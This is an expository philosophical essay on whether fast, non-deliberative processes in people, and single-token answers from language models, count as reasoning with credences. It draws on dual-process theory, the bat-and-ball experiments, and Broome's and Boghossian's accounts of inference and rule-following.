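# Can fast, automatic processes count as reasoning with degrees of belief?

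## The question, the terms and three test cases

People often become more or less confident of something without stopping to think about it. A driver sees a long line of brake lights and is at once less sure of arriving on time. A father hears a cough from the next room and grows more confident that his son has caught his sister's cold. Philosophers call a level of confidence a *credence*, or degree of belief, and they disagree about whether such changes count as reasoning. Some hold that the driver has reasoned, only quickly and without effort, while others reserve the word for something a person does on purpose. An older doubt is whether human reasoning, at any speed, works with degrees of confidence at all or only with plain beliefs. Researchers now read probabilities off language models (programs that continue a text piece by piece), so the same questions have come up for machines.

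Two questions are in play. Is the fast process reasoning? And are the states that it changes credences? It is easy to run them together, because the driver seems to invite a yes to both, but all four combinations of answers occur:

- A racegoer hears that the favourite will not run and is instantly more confident in each of the other horses. If fast reasoning with credences exists, it looks like this.
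- A shopper remembers that it is Sunday and concludes at once that the bank is closed. That looks like reasoning, but plain beliefs are enough to describe it.
- A student walks out of an exam into bright sunshine, her mood lifts, and she feels surer that she passed. Her credence went up, but nothing she thinks about the exam raised it, so few people would call it reasoning.
- Someone hears the word "salt" and thinks of pepper. She has drawn no conclusion, and she is no more confident of anything than before.

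So evidence on one question does not settle the other. An experimenter who shows that people's confidence rises and falls with the evidence has learned something about credences, but perhaps nothing about reasoning. Even if a philosopher shows that a snap conclusion is a real inference, the argument may apply only to plain beliefs.

### Belief and credence

An *outright belief* has no degree attached. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. In these terms, a person can believe a claim, disbelieve it, or withhold judgement, as Jackson sets out in *The relationship between belief and credence*. These three options are too few when we need to distinguish levels of confidence. Jackson believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but she would put her confidence in the first at about 0.9999 and in the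 second at about 0.9. These numbers are credences, which range from 0 (complete confidence that a claim is false) to 1 (complete confidence that it is true).

The numbers used to represent degrees of belief are part of the model, and people need not have them in mind. Before using any numbers, Staffel (2012) explains in *Can there be reasoning with degrees of belief?* that a person's confidence shows in what they are disposed to do and how they decide, and that we use numbers to describe it. Real credences may be much less precise than the notation. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, Jackson allows that they can be fuzzy, irrational and in conflict with one another, but still counts them as mental states of actual people.

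Staffel also distinguishes a credence from an outright belief about a probability. Suppose you know that a coin is bent, but not which way. Your credence in heads may well be 0.5, but because of the bend you don't believe that the coin's chance of landing heads is 0.5. Staffel argues that credences differ from beliefs about probability whatever "probability" means, because a person can be confident to some degree and yet unsure what the probability is. On the "belief-first" views that Jackson describes, by contrast, a credence of 0.9 in rain is a belief that rain is 90% probable. Defenders of these views usually mean probability in light of the evidence, and the bent coin example doesn't count against a view of that kind.

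The traditional way to find out a person's credence is to offer bets. If you would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow, your credence in rain is 0.8. Some early writers defined credence this way, but few do now. Betting is evidence about credences, but it can mislead. Jackson retells an example from Eriksson and Hájek in which a Zen monk gazes at Mount Everest, quite confident of which mountain it is, but no bet would interest him because he has no preferences at all.

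### Coherence and conditionalization

*Coherence* is agreement with the laws of probability. For a finite set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives three conditions: no credence is negative, the credences in the possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in any broader claim equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it holds. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial breaks the second condition. If she bets accordingly, she will buy one ticket for $75 that pays $100 if the claim is true and another for $30 that pays $100 if it is false. She will then have spent $105 to collect $100, a loss of $5 whether or not the claim is true.

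That is a reason to call her credences defective, but incoherence alone does not show that a person has no credences. As Huber notes in *Belief and Degrees of Belief*, probability theory is a standard for an ideally rational thinker and describes people poorly.

Coherence concerns credences at one moment. *Conditionalization* is the standard rule for changing them. On learning E, and nothing more, the new credence in a hypothesis H should equal the old credence in H given E:

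Cr′(H) = Cr(H | E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E), provided that Cr(E) is above 0.

Here Cr is the old set of credences and Cr′ the new one. Staffel gives an example of a race between four horses. Her credences that Aristotle, Bacon, Confucius and Descartes will win are 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15. She then learns from a source she trusts that Aristotle cannot win. Her credence that he will win drops to zero, and the other three, which sum to 0.6, grow in proportion until they sum to 1. This gives 0.5 for Bacon and 0.25 each for Confucius and Descartes, so Bacon is still twice as likely to win as Confucius.

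As the Encyclopedia words the rule, one's credences ought to change *as if* one had gone through these steps, and other procedures with the same effect are acceptable. Conditionalization is a condition on where a thinker starts and where she ends up, so even if a fast process matches the formula perfectly, the match doesn't show how she got there. Reasoning can also occur where the rule doesn't apply. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity accounts for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. His confidence in the theory rightly rose, though he had made no new observation. He was reasoning, but it is hard to describe what he did as conditionalizing on new evidence.

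### A working definition of reasoning

Most parties to the dispute can start from a thin definition of reasoning as forming or revising attitudes (beliefs, credences, intentions and the like) on the basis of other attitudes. This is close to Staffel's definition, which covers one person's thinking, not group deliberation. She calls reasoning a mental *activity* directed at such changes, but her opponents will want to argue over the word "activity", so it is better to leave it out at the start.

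The remaining phrase in the definition, "on the basis of", largely determines which cases count as reasoning. It excludes the student in the sunshine, because neither a mood nor the weather is an attitude about the exam. It includes the careful logician in another of Staffel's examples, who is trying out an unfamiliar proof system and deliberately picks a rule at each step. In the cases in between, one thought merely triggers another, and the definition doesn't settle whether the second is held on the basis of the first. Much of the disagreement is about what must be added to the definition to settle this.

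### Case A: the fiancé at the restaurant

The first test case comes from Staffel. Your friend Waltraud tells you that her fiancé, Gottlob, is away on business. The next day, another friend mentions that he saw Gottlob the night before with another woman, in a dingy restaurant some hours outside the city. You immediately conclude that Gottlob is lying and that the business trip was an excuse. You did not intend to reason about it, so Staffel uses the story against philosophers who hold that all reasoning is intentional.

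She tells it with outright beliefs. It can just as well be told with credences, and then conditionalization applies. The numbers that follow are invented. Let L be the claim that Gottlob lied about the trip, and E the claim that someone saw him at such a restaurant with another woman. Suppose that before the phone call your credence in L was 0.05. Suppose also that you would give such a sighting a chance of 0.2 if he lied and 0.005 if he did not. (It isn't zero, because honest travellers do have dinner with colleagues.) Bayes' theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional credence, then gives:

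Cr(L | E) = (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.005 × 0.95) = 0.01 / 0.01475 ≈ 0.68.

Out of 20,000 travelling fiancés, 1,000 would be lying, and friends would spot 200 of them. Friends would also spot 95 of the 19,000 honest ones. Of the 295 who were spotted, 200 would be liars, or about 68%. The sighting is forty times as likely if he lied, which is enough to raise the probability that he is lying from 0.05 to above one half. With a prior of 0.01, the same sighting would raise it only to about 0.29.

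You didn't consciously do this calculation and couldn't have named the figure 0.005, yet you were suspicious a moment after the call. Perhaps some process in you did the calculation, or a simpler one with a similar result. Or perhaps the story fitted a familiar pattern, and the formula describes the result but not how you reached it.

The two versions of the story also end differently. In Staffel's version you believe outright that Gottlob is lying, while in the version with numbers you are only 68% confident that he is. Jackson reports a view on which an outright belief is just a credence above some threshold, but its defenders disagree about the threshold, and 0.68 may fall short of it. So someone can accept Staffel's verdict that you reasoned without accepting that you reasoned with credences.

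### Case B: the half-second glance

An observer watches a blurred pattern that drifts left or right. It vanishes after half a second. She presses a key to report the direction, and if someone asks, she can say how sure she is.

Unlike the listener in case A, she has learned no sentence that could stand in for E. Huber sets out a rule for evidence of this uncertain kind, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It is easiest to see in the restaurant story. Suppose you suspect that your friend mistook a stranger for Gottlob, so that after the call your credence in E is only 0.9. Jeffrey's rule is to average the two conditional credences, weighted by how confident you now are in each alternative:

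Cr′(L) = 0.9 × Cr(L | E) + 0.1 × Cr(L | not-E) ≈ 0.9 × 0.678 + 0.1 × 0.041 ≈ 0.61.

The rule takes the 0.9 as given, but in case B the interesting step comes before the rule applies. Suppose the glance leaves the observer 0.7 confident that the pattern moved left. Jeffrey's rule covers what should follow from that 0.7, such as how much she should stake on her answer, but not how half a second of blur produced it. If the blur acted on her directly, without passing through anything she believed or expected, then by the working definition she did not reason, because she had no attitude to reason from. Her visual system may well combine signals in a way that resembles Bayes' theorem, but that would be a *subpersonal* process, one that belongs to a part of her, and crediting it to the whole person requires a further argument.

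### Case C: the one-token answer

A language model receives a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In the third case, the prompt contains new evidence and a question, and the model answers in a single token. It writes no intermediate steps, so any revision must happen inside the network.

Researchers already run tests of this kind. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence about a coin, then added new tosses. In one check, they asked for the next outcome as H or T and read only the first token. They also recorded the probability the model gave each letter. Other experimenters ask the model to state a probability. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) includes a prompt requesting a best guess based on the evidence and a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that the guess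 is right.

Neither number is obviously a credence. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used token probabilities as a stand-in for credences and listed this as one of their study's limitations. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) find it plausible that such models have credences, but consider the evidence so far inconclusive. They add that the usual tests might give wrong results even if the credences exist.

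We can also learn very little from a single answer, even where credences are not in doubt. Li and colleagues explain why with an ideal observer who starts with no view about a coin's bias. After k heads in n tosses, this observer's credence in heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). An observer who has seen one head in two tosses therefore has a credence of 0.5, and so does one who has seen twenty heads in forty. If each then sees one more head, the first moves to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51. The two observers were in different states when they gave the same answer, but the difference showed only after new evidence.

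### The decisions to make

Judging cases like these involves eight decisions. The first four arise for both people and machines, the fifth only for people, and the last three only for machines.

1. Is the process really fast and non-deliberative? Psychologists speak of *Type 1* processes, which run automatically and make little demand on working memory, but a quick answer can also come from quick deliberation or from a conclusion reached earlier.
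2. Must reasoning be an intentional act? If so, the listener in case A did not reason, however sensible the suspicion.
3. Is the step from one state to the next an inference, or is it an association or some other automatic transition?
4. Can degrees of belief take part in reasoning at all, as what a thinker reasons from and what she arrives at?
5. Does the evidence on fast human judgement show people revising credences, or would outright beliefs and sensory signals explain it equally well?
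6. What would a machine have to be like, or to do, before it is right to credit it with degrees of belief?
7. Is a language model's confidence coherent, and does it guide what the model does, or is it only a number that an experimenter can extract?
8. When a network's confidence changes within a *forward pass*, a single run from input to output, does it change by inference?

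## How to establish that a process is fast and non-deliberative

In the restaurant story, you suspect Gottlob within a moment of the phone call, but you might have deliberated very quickly or recalled that you had decided months ago not to trust him. To rule out these possibilities, we need to know what makes a process non-deliberative and how to test for it. Most work on both questions comes from *dual-process theory*, a family of psychological theories according to which human thinking uses two types of process, roughly intuition and reflection.

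### The lists of paired features

Dual-process theorists used to describe the two types of process with long lists of opposites. *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (Evans, 2008) collected 22 pairs from the literature. System 1 is supposed to be unconscious, automatic, rapid, associative and shared with animals, while System 2 is conscious, controlled, slow, rule-based and uniquely human. If these features always occurred together, we could time a thought and infer its other features from its speed.

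The features attributed to System 1 don't always occur together, as Evans showed. One example is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one believes its conclusion. Theorists had put this bias down to System 1, which they supposed was evolutionarily ancient, but brain imaging links it to the prefrontal cortex, an area most strongly developed in modern humans. Evans also cites evidence that people can learn to control a complex system without ever knowing a rule they could state. So a person can be unaware of what guides her even when she took a long time to learn it.

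The philosopher Joshua Mugg (2015), in *How Many Minds Do We Need?*, argues that a process can generally have some of the features without the others, and that some effortless processes are evolutionarily recent. (For example, a literate adult can't help reading a short word in front of her, yet writing is only a few thousand years old.) Mugg proposes a single reasoning system that works like a mixing board, with a separate switch or slider for each pair of opposing features. The same system can run consciously but automatically on one task and unconsciously on the next.

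Other critics object to the division itself. Osman wrote in 2004 that single-system accounts fit the evidence for dual theories equally well, and Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) reply that these critics have attacked a "received view" on which all the features must occur together, and that a theory can survive occasional exceptions. This may be enough to defend the theory, but it doesn't help someone judge a single case, because if the features only tend to occur together, finding one doesn't establish the others.

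The pair "associative and rule-based" is especially problematic. Suppose we classify your suspicion of Gottlob as System 1 because it was quick, and then conclude from the list that it was associative. Speed would then be our only evidence that you didn't draw an inference. But whether quick transitions are associative is one of the questions in dispute, so we can't settle it by definition.

### A definition by working memory

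Evans and Stanovich use only a small part of the list to define the two types. A Type 1 process is *autonomous*, meaning roughly that it runs by itself once triggered, and it does not require working memory, the limited store in which we hold and manipulate a few items at a time. A Type 2 process does require working memory. It also involves cognitive decoupling, their term for the ability to keep a supposition separate from one's actual beliefs and think through its consequences. They treat the other features on the list, including speed, consciousness and association, as "typical correlates", and they call it a fallacy to believe that fast processing must be Type 1.

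This definition suits us because it leaves open whether a Type 1 process can be an inference. But it describes only Type 2 precisely, and Type 1 covers whatever remains. Evans had already conceded in 2008 that a sceptic might see only one firm foundation under all these theories, a single conscious working memory system "and everything else". "Everything else" includes habits, stereotypes, practised arithmetic and much more, so we learn little about a process by calling it Type 1. Mugg poses the same worry as a dilemma, in which the theory's defenders must either accept a narrow definition that lacks the explanatory power the theory promised or quietly bring back the old list. A thin definition is good enough here, though, since we only want to know whether the person deliberated.

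Over and Evans, in *Human Reasoning* (2024), distinguish *unconscious* processes, such as those behind vision and understanding speech, from *preconscious* ones, which make us aware of a finished judgement and a feeling of confidence. Type 2 processes also make us aware of their intermediate results, which is why we have some sense of reasoning as we do it. Your suspicion of Gottlob probably comes from a preconscious process, since you are aware of the suspicion but not of the steps that led to it.

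### Deadlines, memory loads and second answers

If deliberation takes time and working memory, an experimenter can limit both and see which answers people still give. The usual procedure is the *two-response method*, in which each person answers the same problem twice.

The experimenter first sets a deadline, using a pilot to measure how long people need just to read the problem and click on an answer. In *Adieu Bias*, a 2024 study of training among French speakers, the deadline was three seconds. Just before the problem appears, participants also see a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid, which they must remember while they answer. Afterwards they pick the pattern out of four candidates. If they pick the wrong one, they may have stopped remembering the dots and used their working memory on the problem instead. The problem then appears again, with no deadline and no dots, and they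 give a considered answer.

The deadline and the load are both needed because some deliberation is quick enough to beat a deadline, and a patient person could deliberate slowly while remembering the dots. Participants also need to be told what kind of answer to give. *Reasoning about climate change* asked for "the very first answer that comes to mind" and collected ratings of agreement from 0 to 100. The method can therefore record quick graded responses as well as right and wrong answers, although a rating of agreement is not the same as a credence.

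### The bat-and-ball studies

The best-known test case is a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is 5 cents. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The essay *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which only 32% of participants got it right.

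In seven studies reported in *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) had people answer the puzzle under time pressure and memory load, then again without either constraint. Those who ended with the correct answer had more often than not been right the first time. Psychologists had long taken the puzzle to show that everybody's intuitive answer is 10 cents, and that the few who answer correctly have deliberated and overruled it. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) had already tested the general claim that good reasoning corrects intuition, in four experiments that used tight deadlines and memory loads on other reasoning problems.

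It is easy to misread this result. The relevant figure is the share of correct final answers that needed no correction:

right both times / (right both times + wrong first and right later).

Suppose 32 people in 100 finish with the right answer, 20 of whom had it from the start and 12 of whom corrected themselves, and nobody who began right went wrong. (Only the 32 comes from real data.) Then 20/32, or about 63%, of the correct answers would be intuitive, even though 80 people in 100 would have had the wrong intuition. Bago and De Neys's finding therefore counts against the claim that correct answers need deliberation, but it doesn't show that intuition is usually correct on this puzzle.

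A related result undermines another popular test for deliberation, which is whether people with higher cognitive ability do better. The old lists included this correlation as a mark of Type 2 processing. *The smart intuitor* measured cognitive capacity and used the two-response method to separate people whose first answer was right from people who corrected themselves. Capacity correlated at 0.44 with correct first answers and at only 0.22 with corrections. So more able people may do better on a task because their intuitions are better.

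Other findings are less favourable to fast reasoning. In the response-time study *Slower is not always better* (2017), people who solved the bat-and-ball problem took significantly longer than those who said 10 cents. That fits the corrective view, but it doesn't refute Bago and De Neys. People without a deadline may have the right answer at once and then spend time checking it, and average response times can't distinguish this from taking longer to find the answer.

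The 2024 study *Does the Cognitive Reflection Test Work with Chinese College Students?* also reports mixed results. Students solved 68% of such problems in an online questionnaire, 87% with pen and paper, and 68% under a strict time limit. The 19-point gap between the last two groups may come partly from the format, since the online group did no better without a strict limit. The last experiment compared limited with unlimited time directly, and students gave the tempting wrong answer significantly more often under time pressure. So some students needed time to answer correctly, though a clear majority of answers were correct without it. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* (2023) reports a similar pattern in the wider literature, with time pressure and cognitive load reducing analytical answers only slightly.

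### De Neys's proposal and the replies to it

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that it is a mistake to assume *exclusivity*, the idea that only deliberation can produce a certain kind of answer. His example is a choice between two trays of marbles, where drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. People often choose the large tray, although it gives them a 9% chance of winning instead of 10%. According to exclusivity, intuition can only count the red marbles, and comparing the ratios requires deliberation.

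De Neys acknowledges that early experiments supported this, but many later ones found no effect, and any effect found in meta-analyses is very small. In studies of cooperation, for example, limiting deliberation raised the share of cooperative choices by an average of 3.1%.

De Neys also argues on conceptual grounds that any theory with two kinds of thinking must explain what makes a person switch from one to the other. If only deliberation can produce the second answer, the person has just one answer in mind before deliberating, so a conflict between answers can't explain why deliberation starts. De Neys therefore proposes that intuition can produce several answers of different strengths. When two of them are about equally strong, the person becomes uncertain. Enough uncertainty triggers deliberation, which ends when the uncertainty has dropped again.

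Some commentators replied that dual-process theorists had given up exclusivity long before, and Evans and Stanovich had indeed rejected the idea that correct answers always come from Type 2. But De Neys is concerned only with problems on which a tempting answer conflicts with a correct one, and the corrective account of one such problem, the bat-and-ball problem, did rely on exclusivity. A better objection is that some answers seem impossible to reach by intuition. Anyone can subtract $1.00 from $1.10 without trying, but the answer of 5 cents has to satisfy two conditions at once, and it is hard to see how it could come to mind automatically in someone who has never met such a problem. Exclusivity might also hold for the choice between answers, if intuition supplies both but only deliberation selects one.

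Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, doubt that existing theory needed De Neys's switch. As Over and Evans report, psychologists had already found that an intuitive answer comes with a "feeling of rightness", and that people are more likely to rethink when the feeling is weak. A weak feeling of rightness could therefore prompt deliberation without any rival answer. Purcell (2025) has since begun to turn the verbal theories into mathematical models, which can be compared on how well they explain people's confidence, speed, accuracy and changes of mind. The checks don't depend on settling whether there are two mechanisms or one. De Neys points out that single-process theorists also distinguish intuition from deliberation, and only deny that they differ in kind.

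Over and Evans make the objection that bears most directly on reasoning. They say it is a mistake, which they call the *normative fallacy*, to infer the type of process from the correctness of the answer. They argue that the tasks behind the claims about logical intuition are very simple, and that people may be responding to the form of a problem without grasping its logic. In experiments they cite by Ghasemi and colleagues, a certain invalid form of argument produced the same quick pull as a valid one. So a quick correct answer is evidence that someone didn't deliberate much, but not yet evidence that she reasoned.

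### What the checks can miss

There is no established threshold of time pressure or memory load that rules out deliberation, as the 2025 paper *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* concedes. The researchers gave people six seconds and four crosses to remember in one study, then 5.5 seconds and five crosses in a larger grid in the next. Tightening the limits is sensible, because if correct first answers then become rarer, some people were probably deliberating under the looser ones. But a limit that suits the average reader still leaves a fast reader a second to spare, which is enough to try 5 cents in the bat-and-ball problem and see that it works. Thompson and colleagues (2018) point to experiments in which people respected logic and probability even under a very challenging deadline, so spare seconds are unlikely to explain every such result.

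These checks can also mislead by keeping people from taking in the problem. Someone memorising dots may misread the question, and someone under time pressure may not finish reading it. Their answers get worse, which looks like the effect of removing deliberation. An experimenter can guard against this by including control problems that are equally long but have no tempting wrong answer. If people fail those as well, the load or time pressure is disrupting more than deliberation.

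Another difficulty is that a fast process may once have been slow and deliberate, and become automatic through practice. The mathematician David Bessis, in *Thinking fast, slow, and super slow*, recalls that when a friend first tried the bat-and-ball problem on him, he said "5¢" straight away, without noticing any calculation. Years of algebra may have made the work automatic. Evans describes a tradition of research on attention and motor skill that treats automatic processes as formerly controlled ones. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, tried to observe this change by giving people 100 versions of the puzzle under the two-response method. People who learned to avoid the error were as likely to do so through an immediate insight as through careful deliberation, so people can acquire a fast skill without first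 practicing it slowly.

By setting a deadline, we can learn only how the person reached her answer today. She may have worked out a new problem by a practised routine, which is non-deliberative now even if it once was deliberative, or she may have merely remembered the answer without working anything out. Changing the numbers in the bat-and-ball problem helps to separate the two, because someone who has memorised "5 cents" will fail when the total is $2.60 and the difference is $2.00, which makes the ball 30 cents. Similarly, if you decided long ago that Gottlob was a liar, you would have suspected him whatever your friend said on the phone, so we should ask how you would have reacted to a more innocent report.

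Asking people whether they deliberated can mislead, because people can sincerely report reasoning that did not produce their answer. Over and Evans describe a 1975 experiment in which Wason and Evans showed people four cards, marked for instance A, D, 3 and 7, and asked which ones they had to turn over to test the claim "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The right choice is A and 7, because only an A without a 3 would disprove the claim. Most people chose A and 3. When the claim was that there is *not* a 3 on the other side, they again chose A and 3, which was now correct. Evidently they were picking the cards that the claim mentioned. Yet they gave logical-sounding reasons for their choices, saying they were trying to disprove the claim when it contained "not" and to confirm it when it didn't.

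### Boghossian's "System 1.5"

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, gives an example that fits neither System 1 nor System 2. He wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. The inference resembles System 1 because it is quick, relatively automatic and needs hardly any attention. But he is conscious of it, and he, rather than some mechanism in him, draws the conclusion. Boghossian calls such thinking "System 1.5" and restricts his account of inference to this level and above.

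Boghossian needs a category between System 1 and System 2 partly because of how he reads System 1. He quotes Kahneman's description of it as working automatically and quickly, with little effort and no sense of voluntary control, and takes this to mean reasoning that is subpersonal and below consciousness. Kahneman's description doesn't require that, and we would readily attribute one standard example of System 1, an intuitive verdict on a thought experiment, to the person. On Evans and Stanovich's definition, the rain inference might be Type 1, provided that people can still make it under a memory load. Evans and Stanovich accept that both types of process can have conscious and non-conscious aspects.

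The example shows why speed, automaticity and lack of awareness need to be assessed separately. Timing a response measures only speed, and it can include more than the process of interest. In the half-second glance, the pattern is shown for half a second, but the observer may think for another five seconds before she presses the key. To establish automaticity, we need to know whether the process would run just as well with working memory occupied, and whether the person could have held it back. A language model's one-token answer needs other tests, since there is no human working memory to load. We also need to distinguish awareness of the starting point and conclusion from awareness of the steps between them, because a person can have the first without the second.

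Your suspicion of Gottlob was fast and probably automatic, though nobody has tested whether it was automatic by having you memorise dots during a phone call. You were aware of what Waltraud had told you, what your friend said, and the conclusion, but perhaps of nothing in between. In these respects, the suspicion resembles the inference about the wet streets. But Boghossian also describes that inference as a voluntary mental action, and it is much less clear that you could have chosen not to suspect Gottlob.

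## Deciding whether reasoning must be an intentional act

You may have been unable to stop yourself suspecting Gottlob, but that alone doesn't show that you weren't reasoning. People rarely choose their conclusions. A student who works through a proof can't decline to believe the theorem at the end, yet nobody doubts that she reasoned. But she chose to work through the proof, whereas you didn't choose to work anything out when your friend rang. Several philosophers think this difference matters because they hold that reasoning is something a person does on purpose.

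### The intentionality argument

Staffel uses the writings of Paul Grice, John Broome and Joseph Raz to construct an argument that System 1 can't do genuine reasoning with degrees of belief, and then argues against it. The first premise is that genuine reasoning is an active, intentional process. The second is that if System 1 carried out what we call reasoning with degrees of belief, that process would not be active and intentional, because System 1 can start work without the person intending it and she can't observe how it reaches its result. So if System 1 does carry out what we call reasoning with degrees of belief, it isn't genuine reasoning.

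This conclusion doesn't apply to a gambler who works out odds on paper, but it is awkward for anyone who believes that ordinary people reason with credences, because few of us do much conscious arithmetic with probabilities. Staffel herself appeals to the larger capacity of System 1 to explain how we manage. The argument isn't specific to credences, though. If it works, it works equally well against snap conclusions that involve only plain beliefs, such as the shopper's that the bank is closed.

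Whether reasoning must be an intentional act depends largely on what the reasoner has to intend. Staffel describes her opponents as requiring an intention to produce a particular conclusion in a particular way. Read literally, that would exclude nearly all reasoning, since someone who has already chosen her conclusion is usually just making a case for it. In Grice's more careful wording, which Staffel quotes, the reasoner intends whatever she produces to follow, at least informally, from her premises. She can intend this before she knows what the conclusion will be, just as you can set out to add up a bill without intending any particular total.

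Broome mainly requires that reasoning be *active*, something you do rather than something that merely happens in you. His detailed explanation of how this is possible leaves more room for quick inferences to count as reasoning than Staffel's argument suggests.

### Operating on contents by a rule

One belief can cause another without any reasoning. In *Responses*, a reply to critics of his 2013 book *Rationality Through Reasoning*, Broome asks you to imagine noticing the sun go down behind a tree on a hilltop. This reminds you that a building stood there long ago, which you had completely forgotten. Your belief about the sun caused your belief about the building, but you didn't infer the second from the first.

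In *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, Broome gives an example of a process that can be reasoning. You believe that if platypuses lay eggs, they are not mammals. You then see one lay an egg and come to believe that platypuses are not mammals. (In fact they are, but one can reason from a false premise.) In his view, you reasoned if you derived the content of the new belief from the contents of the other two by applying a rule. Here the rule is probably *modus ponens*: from p, and if p then q, derive q.

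These requirements are less demanding than they sound. You don't need to know explicitly what the rule is, just as you can speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar. The rule can also be a bad one. Someone who infers p from q and "if p then q" is still reasoning, though badly. Broome also allows the new belief to come "either immediately or at some later time", so reasoning can be fast. He does require you to be conscious of the contents, but this is because he has limited his topic to conscious reasoning, and he adds that unconscious reasoning probably exists too.

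He rejects what he calls the "jogging model", on which calling your premises to mind sets off an automatic process that produces the conclusion. In a passage that Staffel quotes, he objects that such reasoning "would scarcely be an act of yours", because all you would do is call up the premises. She understandably took him to be excluding System 1 altogether.

But she was quoting a 2009 manuscript of the book, where Broome defined reasoning as *saying to yourself* the contents of your premise-attitudes and then applying a rule to them. A suspicion that arrives without inner speech doesn't meet that definition. Broome's own summary of the published book, *Précis* (2016), defines reasoning more loosely, as operating on the contents of your attitudes, following a rule that guides you by setting up a standard of correctness. He doesn't assume there that we must put our reasoning into words, though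 he thinks there is a case for that view. So we need to know whether someone can follow a rule automatically.

### Seeming right and the steady disposition

A falling stone moves according to a law, but it isn't following a rule. If a disposition makes you say "54" when someone asks what nine times six is, it isn't obvious that you are doing anything more than the stone is. Boghossian raised this worry about every attempt to explain rule-following by dispositions. He thought such explanations would leave us with nothing more than some thoughts causing others.

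In *Comments on Boghossian*, Broome (2012) replies that the disposition is more complex, because someone who follows a rule is disposed both to give a certain answer and for that answer to *seem right* to her. If one person says 125 when asked to pick a number at random, and another says 125 when asked for 68 + 57, only the second person's answer seems right by a rule of arithmetic. An answer can seem right without a particular feeling, just as a journey can seem normal without a sensation of normality. But you must recognise that checking the answer would make sense, and you must be disposed to stop thinking it right if the check contradicted it. You may never check the answer, but you could, whereas a random pick leaves nothing to check.

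The person who says "54" has learnt her tables and answers spontaneously, and Broome counts her as following the rule of multiplication. She could check by asking herself the question again, or by subtracting 6 from 60. So a person can follow a rule, in his sense, without effort or delay.

A further difficulty goes back to Wittgenstein. If the only standard is what seems right to you, whatever you answer is right, and it means nothing to say that you followed a rule. We can't solve this by appealing to the true rules of arithmetic, because a person may be following a peculiar rule of his own. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who adds 2 to 1000, gets 1004, and believes this is what the teacher wanted. The pupil isn't just blurting out a number, even though he isn't following the ordinary rule of addition.

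Broome's solution is what he calls a *steady disposition*. Suppose you add up a long column of figures ten times, and get 4,317 eight times, 4,307 once and 4,371 once. Each total seemed right when you got it, but you are steadily disposed to reach 4,317, so the other two were slips by your own rule. If you had got ten different totals, you would have had no standard at all. The pupil who gets 1004 does have one, provided he would keep getting 1004, so his answer is right by his own rule even though it is wrong by everybody else's.

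Boghossian still doubts that dispositions, however complex, can guide a person. Broome answers that in a causal world only dispositions can explain what anyone does, and that our actions can have causes and still be ours. He points out that when you sign a letter, subpersonal processes determine exactly how your fingers move, yet you are still the one who signs. But if such processes underlie everything we do, finding one behind a person's quick inference doesn't show that she did nothing, so Broome has given up the simplest reason for excluding System 1.

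Slow reasoning gives him another reason to be lenient. To work out 68 + 57, you might start with 8 + 7, get 15 without calculating, carry the 1, and continue through steps that are each about as spontaneous as "54". Broome accepts that some rule-following has to be "blind", since otherwise we would have to reason about how to apply every rule, and could not explain reasoning as rule-following. But if taking one blind step isn't doing something, it is hard to see how taking ten of them could be. A defender of the intentionality argument can reply that the ten steps are part of a sum you set out to do, whereas a lone snap inference isn't part of anything you set out to do.

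### Trying the account on quick inferences

Boghossian's quick inference from last night's rain to wet streets easily meets most of these conditions. He is aware of both premises, and the conclusion follows by modus ponens. If his wife told him that it had rained only in the next town, he would reconsider. It is a better example than "54", because a person who knows her tables may simply remember the product rather than derive it. So by these standards, an inference can be quick and nearly effortless and still be something the thinker does.

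Case A is harder because, to get from the two reports to suspecting a lie, you also relied on things you know about engaged couples, business trips and dingy restaurants, and you were probably not conscious of those. You can't reach the conclusion by modus ponens from the conscious beliefs. You may have followed some rule for finding the most likely explanation, in the loose way people follow rules of grammar. The suspicion also seemed right in Broome's sense. If someone asked whether the woman might have been a client, you would see the point of the question, go back over the story and perhaps change your mind.

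We can extend the idea of a steady disposition to credences. Suppose you think the story through afresh on five evenings and end up about 0.7 confident each time. Then you have a standard, and if you find yourself at 0.95 after a bad day at work, you have departed from it. If your confidence wanders between 0.2 and 0.9, there is no particular degree that you count as right, though you may still have a steady disposition to be suspicious. (Broome's rules apply to contents marked with a type of attitude, such as belief or intention, and it is a further question whether a degree of confidence can be such a mark.)

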